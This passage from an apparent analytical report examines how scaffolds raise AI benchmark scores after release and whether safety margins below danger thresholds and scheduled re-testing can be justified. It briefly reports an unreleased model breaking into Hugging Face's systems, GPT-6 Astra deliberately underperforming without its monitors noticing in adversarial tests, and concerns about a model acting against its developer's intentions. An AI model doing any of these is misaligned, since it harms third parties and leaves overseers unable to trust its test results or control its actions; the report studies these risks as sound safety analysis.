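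The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives one model's scores in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the history when it gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

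These two scores also differ in how much reasoning the testers asked of the model. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, the whole test cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness, so a larger budget cannot explain the Provider Adapter's better results. In the Standard harness, the model seems to have wasted much of its effort working out again what it had already understood.

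TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. That earlier model was tested in the Standard harness, so part of the apparent progress between the two models came from the scaffold.

Developers deciding whether a model is safe to release worry more about its hacking ability than about its skill at puzzle games or bug fixes. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an adversary could improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, at capture-the-flag exercises without outside information or a stronger model. The adversary had eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor. On a test set of 36 exercises from a competition for high school students, performance rose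 by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A baseline score of 50%, for instance, would have risen to above 70%.

That is a large gain for a tiny budget, but it doesn't show how much the scaffold alone contributed, because the changes Wei and colleagues studied also included further training and repeated attempts. The set also has only 36 exercises, so each one counts for almost 3 percentage points. They mostly adapted techniques that other researchers had already published, so the result mainly shows how much a plain test can understate what a model can do at the time.

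### Effects that change sign

A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Princeton leaderboard's results for 18 models, most of which had run in both a general scaffold and one built for the test. The specialised scaffolds improved accuracy in most cases. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it improved some models and made others worse. In the strongest cases, a model reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance. The researchers caution that the specialised scaffolds may be fitted too closely to their own tests.

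*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds change safety scores, which reflect how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Gringras ran six models on four tests of traits such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), first without a scaffold and then in three different ones, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

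Some effects on single models were much larger than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Much of this seems to have happened because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so most copies of the model were answering an open question. Changing only the format of a question, without a scaffold, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the tests he compared, including one of general knowledge. A lower score in this experiment does not mean that the model had become more dangerous, and none of the four tests in the main experiment measured a dangerous capability. But because a scaffold can affect models so differently, its effect on one model can't be assumed for the next, and a single margin for all models is harder to defend.

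### Gains after release

To measure a gain after release, evaluators have to record the best score anyone can get at release and again months later, using the same model, tasks, grading and computing budget. Ideally, they would also rerun the older scaffolds to check that nothing else had changed. Few published results come close to meeting these conditions.

Public leaderboards could help show how much new scaffolds add, because outsiders keep submitting new agents built on the same models. But *HAL*, the leaderboard from Princeton's SAgE team, can't supply a series of results over time. It has stopped adding new models, and Gundlach and colleagues state that its data are not enough to show how scaffolds have improved.

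Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, is more useful. Each entry pairs a model with a scaffold and has a date. The current version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own scaffold, Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5 has 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each model's two entries have the same date, so the gaps are again differences between scaffolds on a single day.

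Several websites keep copies of results for the previous version, 2.0, which has a longer history. Unbiased AI Bench's *Terminal-Bench 2* lists a score of 62.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 6 February 2026. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists ten scaffolds with a Claude Opus model as of March 2026. The model is evidently Opus 4.6, since its score in Terminus 2 is also 62.9% and its score in a scaffold called Capy, 75.3%, matches the Opus 4.6 entry in Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

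OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 75.1% in a result dated 6 February, and later reached 78.4% with a scaffold called SageAgent. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* lists GPT-5.5's first entry, in April, at 82.0% with Codex. By August, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed it at 84.7% with a scaffold called NexAU-AHE. The following table adds METR's result for GPT-4, which covers the longest period.

| Model | Test | Early score | Later score | Time between | Gain in points | Sources |
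|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | METR's 195 tasks | 30% | 38% | Up to 9 months | 8 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.9% | 75.3% | Under 2 months | 12.4 | Unbiased AI Bench, Wizwand |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 78.4% | Up to 6 months | 3.3 | Unbiased AI Bench, Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 84.7% | Up to 4 months | 2.7 | Codesota, Snorkel AI |

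The data cover four models and two sets of tasks, over periods of no more than nine months, which is too little to estimate a rate of gain. None of the tests was designed to measure a dangerous capability.

The individual figures are weak too. The 12.4-point gain for Opus 4.6 is measured from Terminus 2, a plain scaffold that may not have been the best available in February. Capy may also have existed before the model did, in which case some or all of the gain is under-elicitation. The same list has a higher score for Opus 4.6, 81.8% with a scaffold called ForgeCode. The table leaves it out because a ForgeCode entry with another model, which also scored 81.8% and was second on the leaderboard in April, had disappeared from the top ten by August while lower-scoring entries remained.

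The gains for the two OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench are within the range of chance. Each score for GPT-5.5 has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the later figure is the best of three that Snorkel AI lists (82.2%, 83.1% and 84.7%). If all three scaffolds were equally good, chance would put the best about 1 point above their average. GPT-5.5 also had only 18 points left to gain on this test. Some builders don't publish their improvements, so the best public score may be lower than the best score anyone has reached.

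The table leaves out three larger increases that also came to light after a model's release. Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench in about a week, and Claude Code was already on the market, so that gain is under-elicitation by the definition used earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes another case of under-elicitation. In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and by summarising old history instead of deleting it. The model also produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a tester who knew about them could have found the gain immediately.

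Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the most dramatic claim. Published about six weeks after Claude Opus 5 came out, it reports a score of 99.95% for the model with the Strands scaffold, against an official score of 30.16%. If the two scores are comparable, an outside scaffold would have added almost 70 points. But Strands Agents ran the test itself, and the official score comes from a set of games that ARC Prize keeps partly private, so the two scores may not be for the same games. The Provider Adapter result for Astra makes a very large gain plausible and suggests that it came from better handling of memory, which OpenAI had already described in July.

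A better design keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold. According to the software company Future AGI, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested one model in 35 successive releases of a coding scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers traced swings in quality to the scaffold itself. Newer releases are therefore not always better, but an attacker can keep using whichever one worked best. The study also follows only one product. To estimate $\hat s$, researchers would need to test a fixed model with the best scaffold available in each month, on tests of dangerous skills.

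### Other reasons why a score can rise

Even a dated series would be hard to interpret, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to new scaffolds.

**Repairs to the test.** In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1%, though neither the model nor the scaffold had changed. On CORE-Bench, the Princeton team corrected its grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth that could no longer be reproduced, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Comparing the original 42% with the final 95% would therefore overstate the scaffold's effect by 17 points. Such errors tend to surface only once agents can solve tasks in ways the designers didn't expect, so repairs often coincide with real progress.

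**Leaked test items.** The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have seen the projects, and even the bug reports, in training. Because a model's parameters do not change after release, its training exposure to the test items is the same in both tests, and subtracting the earlier score from the later one removes part of the error. A new scaffold can bring the problem back, however, because an agent with internet access may find the published answer, and people who build scaffolds can tune them to the public tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes blocking network access in Epoch's own runs and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

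**Silent changes to the model.** A company can update a model without changing its name. METR avoided this by using dated versions of GPT-4, and it left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model. The service that runs a model can also change while the parameters stay the same. Epoch AI found that outside hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, with cut-off answers and other faults that they usually fix over time. A model's score can therefore rise in the months after release because its host has fixed bugs. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on one test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. Researchers who run their own copy of an open-weight model can rule out most of these changes.

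**Larger computing budgets.** Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a direct answer, so some of the apparent gain from better scaffolds comes from more computation. METR dealt with this by giving every agent 500,000 tokens per task, a point at which scores had levelled off. Machine resources also affect scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, scaffold and tasks under six different resource limits, success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer attempts crashed. In February 2026 Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified all at once. Scores improved significantly, but the totals don't show how much of the gain came from the scaffold. An attacker benefits from a bigger budget as much as from a better scaffold, but a developer could have used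 the same budget before release, so that part of the gain belongs in $\hat u$ and not in $\hat s$.

**The tests differ from the dangerous tasks.** Nearly all of these measurements concern programming, research chores or puzzles. Companies already train their models heavily on programming and build their best scaffolds for it. METR suspected that more dangerous skills could be further from what OpenAI had optimised, which would leave more easy improvements for outsiders to find. Gains on dangerous tasks could also be smaller than those measured. Wei and colleagues point out that in computer security an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, which makes it easy to improve an agent by trial and error. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, so a gain on hacking exercises is poor evidence of how much a new scaffold would help someone trying to make a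 biological weapon.

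## Whether a single margin can be justified

Measured gains from new scaffolds vary widely, and few of them come from tests of dangerous skills. A developer could respond by choosing one generous margin and keeping every model at least that far below every threshold. The argument for this is mostly practical, because the margin takes effect before anyone knows how large the later gains will be. But it is hard to show that any single margin is large enough and doesn't also hold back many harmless models.

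### What a margin offers

A margin starts protecting people on the day a model is released. Re-evaluation can measure a new scaffold's effect only after someone has built it, and by then an attacker may already be using it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a related reason for buffers. Developers can't run evaluations constantly, so tests have to trigger early enough for them to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

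A margin kept at release also remains in place without anyone's later cooperation. This matters because a developer may lose interest in an old model or go out of business, and it can't recall a model whose parameters it has published.

Developers can hardly avoid making some allowance for capabilities that other people may find in a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no group of testers can draw out a model's capabilities as fully as the internet will after release, so developers have to extrapolate and set their thresholds accordingly. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that state-backed attackers may have data that testers lack, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and suggest sufficiently conservative thresholds as a remedy.

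Outsiders can also check a numerical rule, provided that the developer publishes the test and the score. Seeking a common measure, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits in November 2026, based partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity depends on the model and the text it has to predict, so a better scaffold doesn't change it. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need a separate margin for everything scaffolds can add.

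A wide margin is easiest to defend for a model far behind the frontier. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers of such models. Its conditions for calling a model safe include scoring substantially lower on easy-to-run tests than the leading models of, for example, early 2024. Outsiders have had more than two years to build scaffolds around those models. If none of those models has become dangerous in that time, a much weaker model probably won't either. A developer can't use this evidence for a model stronger than anything already released.

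### Why one number is hard to defend

The same scaffold can affect two models differently. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.5 but hurt Claude Opus 4.1. A margin large enough for the newer model would have been needlessly strict for the older one. The developer could set a separate margin for each model and threshold, but it would need evidence for each margin.

Gains can also come in jumps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a jump on CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it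 could try several times.

No plausible margin in test points would have covered that jump. However, Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to tool use and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in steps), among other techniques. Both were already well known, so most of the jump was probably under-elicitation that better testing could have found before release. The case is strong evidence against trusting a weak test, but it doesn't show that outsiders invent techniques this powerful after a careful test.

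Simple arithmetic explains why a modest improvement can produce a jump. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has to get every step right. If its chance at each step is 80%, independently of the others, it completes the attack about 1% of the time. A scaffold that catches enough mistakes to raise the chance at each step to 95% changes the result dramatically:

$$
0.80^{20}\approx 0.01, \qquad 0.95^{20}\approx 0.36 .
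$$

A tester who measured single steps would record a 15-point gain, even though the attack went from almost never working to working about a third of the time.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is roughly continuous, meaning that general capabilities don't make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. If this assumption holds, it would help justify a margin, although a single dangerous skill could still jump. They avoid assuming any limit on progress per month, because AI systems might speed up AI research. Their assumption therefore gives some support to a buffer in effective compute but none to a buffer in calendar time.

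Barnett and Thiergart object more fundamentally to buffers that rely on an easier warning test. Such buffers work only if models pass the easy test well before they acquire the dangerous skill. The gap may be smaller than the developer expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests. There may also be no gap, if a single improvement, such as a better elicitation method, raises scores on the warning test and the dangerous task together. A low score on the warning test before release would then offer little protection.

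The period that the margin has to cover also has no fixed end. If gains keep accumulating, any fixed margin eventually runs out. A company that hosts its own model can end that period by withdrawing the model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. The set-up also starts to change soon after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and introduced with it an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up. The company planned to make the feature Astra's default within weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By 29 September, it had added an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents built on the same model.

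Even with a perfect forecast of later scaffolds, developers would still be uncertain how capable the model was when they tested it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything the model can do. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still gain the missing skills from examples and instructions in its prompt.

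OpenAI largely accepts this. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it decides what safeguards a model needs, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI says it includes this uncertainty in its assessments and reassesses its tests as techniques change, but it does not say how large an allowance it makes. It sets scores in advance on its automated tests to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and a group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence.

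Testers also disagree about how much effort to put into elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart want them to outperform potential attackers. Shah and colleagues think that putting in more high-quality work than an attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They point out that a model's score can always be improved further, and call the right amount of elicitation "an open question". The amount of effort determines how much of the total gap the buffer must cover. A 20-point buffer might be ample after months of expert work but far too small after an afternoon with a plain scaffold.

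Companies can at least state which attackers they have in mind. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 75% on this criterion because it tied the testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers. They still wanted the framework to specify those resources and the computing power used for fine-tuning.

### The Hubinger exchange

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, debated the size of the problem with a critic online in 2023. Hubinger had written that capability tests could be reliable and robust, given fine-tuning and careful engineering. The critic replied that new elicitation techniques arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system built around a model may be capable of much more than the model alone. The critic added that testers were competing with everyone else in the world to find these improvements, and that their privileged access to the model was unlikely to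 make up for that.

Hubinger conceded that his statement had probably been too strong, but he still thought the problem was "not that bad". He argued that gains from scaffolds didn't generally seem large, especially compared with gains from scaling up the model. METR's experiment with GPT-4, published the next year, fitted this view, since OpenAI's training raised the model's score far more than METR's scaffolds did.

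The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit it less well. In the same Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, changing Astra's scaffold added another 36 points, which brought it close to the maximum score. The gap between models was still larger, but the effect of the scaffold was also substantial.

The comparison with scaling is also not very relevant to a buffer. A developer tests a larger model before release and so has a chance to notice the gain, but a gain from an outside scaffold comes without a new test. If the model is already close to a threshold, even a small gain of this kind can take it across.

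Hubinger also suggested testing directly for the skills that let a model benefit from better scaffolds, such as correcting its own errors. This is sensible because a tester can measure such a skill before anyone has built a scaffold that uses it. But the tester has to guess which skill will matter. Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have come mainly from better handling of memory, and a test of self-correction might not have predicted it.

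His main point, though, was that the problem mostly affects models released on a large scale. A developer could keep its largest model for its own safety research, or give it only to a few partners whose scaffolds it can test. Once models became good enough at self-correction, the developer could refuse any deployment whose scaffold it hadn't tested. It would then no longer need to forecast what unknown people will build.

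Companies have not generally limited themselves in this way. OpenAI describes Astra as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed, so the critic's worry about the ingenuity of outside users applies to it. Still, outsiders don't always beat a competent tester. METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds. Hubinger may well have been right about the typical gain, but a buffer also has to cover rare large gains, where the critic's argument is strongest.

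### How long testers keep an advantage

A developer can try to stay ahead of outsiders by giving its testers advantages that users don't have. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, run it at its highest settings and use the best scaffolds available at the time. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the parameters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends tools and scaffolds, especially for cyber tests, and fine-tuning on specialised material, especially for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

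These advantages can work as a buffer. Write $B^{+}(M_0,0)$ for the score that testers get with them before release, and $C_{\text{user}}(M_0,t)$ for the best score that users without them can get at time $t$. The inability argument holds as long as

$$
C_{\text{user}}(M_0,t)\;\le\;B^{+}(M_0,0)\;<\;T .
$$

The developer then needs no separate allowance for later scaffolds. This margin also comes from a measurement of the model rather than from judgement. It is too small once outsiders' new methods add more capability than the testers gained from their special access.

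How soon that happens depends on which advantage the testers have. A version without refusals puts them ahead of ordinary users, but not ahead of someone who can trick the released model into answering. It keeps testers from underestimating the model but adds little else. The advantage from fine-tuning can last longer, because users of a hosted model can't fine-tune it unless the company sells them access. The best scaffold available at the time of testing gives no lasting advantage, because outsiders can use it too and then improve on it.

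Most of the advantage testers get from special access disappears if someone else obtains the model's parameters. Publishing the parameters gives them to everyone, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that an attacker could steal them. In 2024 they cited expert opinion that determined states could steal the parameters of leading models. A safety argument based on the testers' special access therefore depends on the company's security.

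It also matters who the attacker is. Testers can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can match a state with large resources and secret expertise. This may matter less for a model no better than human experts, since such a state could use its own experts. The state would have more reason to invest in elicitation if the model gave it new abilities or let it automate attacks on a large scale.

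Barnett and Thiergart also think that later models may depend less on scaffolds because developers train them to act as agents from the start, but they call this prediction very uncertain. If they are right, the allowance for later scaffolds could shrink. The evidence so far is mixed. Scaffolds made less difference to stronger models on SWE-bench Verified, but on ARC-AGI-3 they made a very large difference to one of the strongest.

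### What a large margin costs

A margin by design stops some models that would have remained harmless. If the scores of a developer's successive models on a dangerous-capability test rise by $r$ points a month, a buffer of $b$ points makes the developer act $b/r$ months earlier. At 2 points a month, a 20-point buffer means that for ten months the developer must either add stronger safeguards to its new models or not release them, although none has reached the threshold.

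OpenAI's experience in 2026 illustrates the burden of stricter safeguards. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework, for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold and stopped many jobs involving Astra until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

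The break-in accounts for part of this burden, and the alarm about Astra proved correct. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A false alarm would have imposed a similar burden for much less benefit. The burden also continued after Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

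Competition makes such burdens harder to bear. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In its November proposal, OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors.

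A strict margin also gives companies a reason to rewrite their rules, since that can be easier than obeying them. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the lowest two of its framework's four danger levels, Low and Medium, because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the two levels had helped people think about the capabilities of different models. Removing them did not make releases easier, because they had required no safeguards, but it did take away public markers of how close a model was to danger.

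In February 2026, safety experts and OpenAI disagreed over the wording of a rule. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High, the level below Critical, in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to add the required protections against the model acting on its own against the company's intentions. OpenAI answered that these applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated.

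The 2025 framework uses that phrase in describing the risk. Its list of safeguards requires protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use and does not repeat the condition, so both readings have some basis in the text. OpenAI's defence was itself an inability argument, because it relied on the model lacking autonomy. A numerical margin would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which capabilities a model had to have for the rule to apply.

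The framework had even more trouble with the Critical level. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By 18 August 2026, Astra was possibly there, and OpenAI had still only promised a revision. It had added many protections in the meantime, so the delay is not evidence that it lowered its standards, but it was still working out its rules for Critical models while developing one that might be Critical.

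### Inability arguments in 2026

Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported his forecast and explained why low scores were becoming rare. One test of laboratory knowledge came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting errors in experimental instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

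OpenAI described the same change in its 2025 framework. It said its models' limitations had "until now" given it confidence that they were safe to release, but it expected to soon have systems that would need reliable safeguards. Shah and colleagues say that once a model reaches a threshold, an inability argument is no longer enough, and the developer has to show that its protections work.

Shlegeris was right about some dangers. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI says that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so there is no higher threshold to set a buffer below. An outsider's new scaffold could still make Astra more dangerous, but safety now depends on whether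 the safeguards can cope with that.

For other dangers, companies still rely on a model's inability to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but states that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic similarly places Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not at the more demanding CB-2. In such cases, the developer uses safeguards for the threshold the model has reached, but still needs a margin below the one it hasn't.

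It is difficult to measure a margin from the remaining thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineering assistant. One sign of the Critical level is a model that outperforms human research scientists. Another is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A developer that waited for this second sign would have no margin, because it can observe the speed-up only after it has happened.

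A low score may also mean less than it used to. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the findings still weaken any claim that a model failed a test because it lacked the skill. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to such sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it. Alternatively, they can assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored, which serves as a margin for a gap the test cannot measure.

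Developers can't simply abandon inability arguments, because the alternative is also immature. In September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases for its models "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. For a model that may be just below a threshold, the developer has to choose between a margin it can't calculate with confidence and safeguards it can't yet fully prove effective. The margin is easier to defend if the developer limits it to one model and one threshold, states which attackers it assumes, and sets a date when it expires unless someone repeats the test.

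## Re-testing released models on a schedule

A margin that expires after a set time works only if somebody repeats the test when that time is up. The repeat test has to use current scaffolds, or it will miss what outsiders have learned to do with the model since its release. Testers also need a way to check that a higher score came from the new scaffold, because scores can rise for other reasons.

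### How a re-evaluation works

A developer or an outside institute can re-evaluate released models in six steps:

1. Select the models. The list should cover every model that people can still use, including older ones and open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Testers start with the models whose last scores came closest to the warning level.
2. Choose current scaffolds. These should include the strongest public scaffold for the kind of task and any that outsiders have built around the particular model. Testers adjust them on practice questions that they keep out of the final test.
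3. Repeat the old configuration. Testers run the model in its original scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget as before release. This is the control run.
4. Run the new configuration on the same tasks, with the same grading and budget. If attackers can now afford more computation, testers add another run with a larger budget.
5. Compare the new run with the control, and the control with the original score.
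6. Revise the safety argument. The developer replaces the old score, works out how much of the buffer is left and sets the next test date. If the model has passed the warning level, the developer adds safeguards or withdraws it.

It is tempting to skip the control run, since the developer already has a score for the old configuration. But without it, testers can't tell how much of a change came from the scaffold. Write $B_0$ for a score from the original test and $B_t$ for a score from the repeat. The total change is then

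$$
B_t(M,H_1)-B_0(M,H_0)=\underbrace{B_t(M,H_1)-B_t(M,H_0)}_{\text{new scaffold}}+\underbrace{B_t(M,H_0)-B_0(M,H_0)}_{\text{everything else}} .
$$

The control run supplies $B_t(M,H_0)$, which appears in both terms.

The model from the earlier example scored 35% before release, against a warning level of 40% and a threshold of 60%. A year later it scored 52% in a new scaffold, an apparent gain of 17 points. The control run scored 43%, so the new scaffold added 9 of those points and something else added the other 8.

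How the developer should treat the other 8 points depends on their cause. If the test's maintainers repaired faulty tasks, experts have to set the 60% threshold again, because they based it on the faulty version. If the company hosting the model fixed a bug, users can do more with the model than before, and all 17 points count against the buffer. Testers can distinguish these cases by keeping a copy of the original tasks and running the control on both versions. The Terminal-Bench repair raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, which a tester without a control could have mistaken for a gain from a new scaffold.

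A control run also helps testers judge whether a gain is just luck. Suppose the test has 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two unrelated scores has one of about 7, so a 9-point gain could easily be chance. But the control and the new run use the same tasks, which lets testers compare them task by task. If the new scaffold solves $g$ tasks that the old one failed, and fails $l$ tasks that the old one solved, the standard error of the gain over $n$ tasks is approximately

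$$
\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}\,} .
$$

With 12 tasks gained and 3 lost, the standard error is just under 4 points. The 9-point gain is more than twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

At release, the developer has to archive the exact model version, the scaffold's code, the tasks and the grading program so that the control run is possible later. Outsiders can do the same for an open-weight model, but for a hosted model they depend on the company to keep the old version available and to say whether it has changed anything.

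### METR's re-measurements

METR has measured the time horizons of several models more than once, and the results changed even though the models were the same. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find the horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

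$$
P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(L/h)^{\beta}},
$$

where $L$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $L=h$ the model succeeds half the time.

METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026 it switched to a larger task set with more long tasks, and its estimate for the model rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. The 11% increase is weak evidence about Opus 4.5's capabilities, because the first estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR had changed its testing software along with the tasks.

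A correction in March 2026 then lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall to 4 hours 16 minutes, below the first estimate. Someone comparing only the first and last figures might conclude that the model had become weaker. Testers who change their tasks or calculations therefore need to apply the new method to the old results before comparing them.

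In June 2026, METR had three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. A developer with such results has no single score to put into the release rule. Using the highest value is the cautious choice, but a measurement problem could then trigger expensive safeguards.

### What companies have promised

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 include a commitment on when or how often to test. But a promise to act every few months could mean running new tests with new scaffolds, repeating an old test, or writing a new report about results the developer already has.

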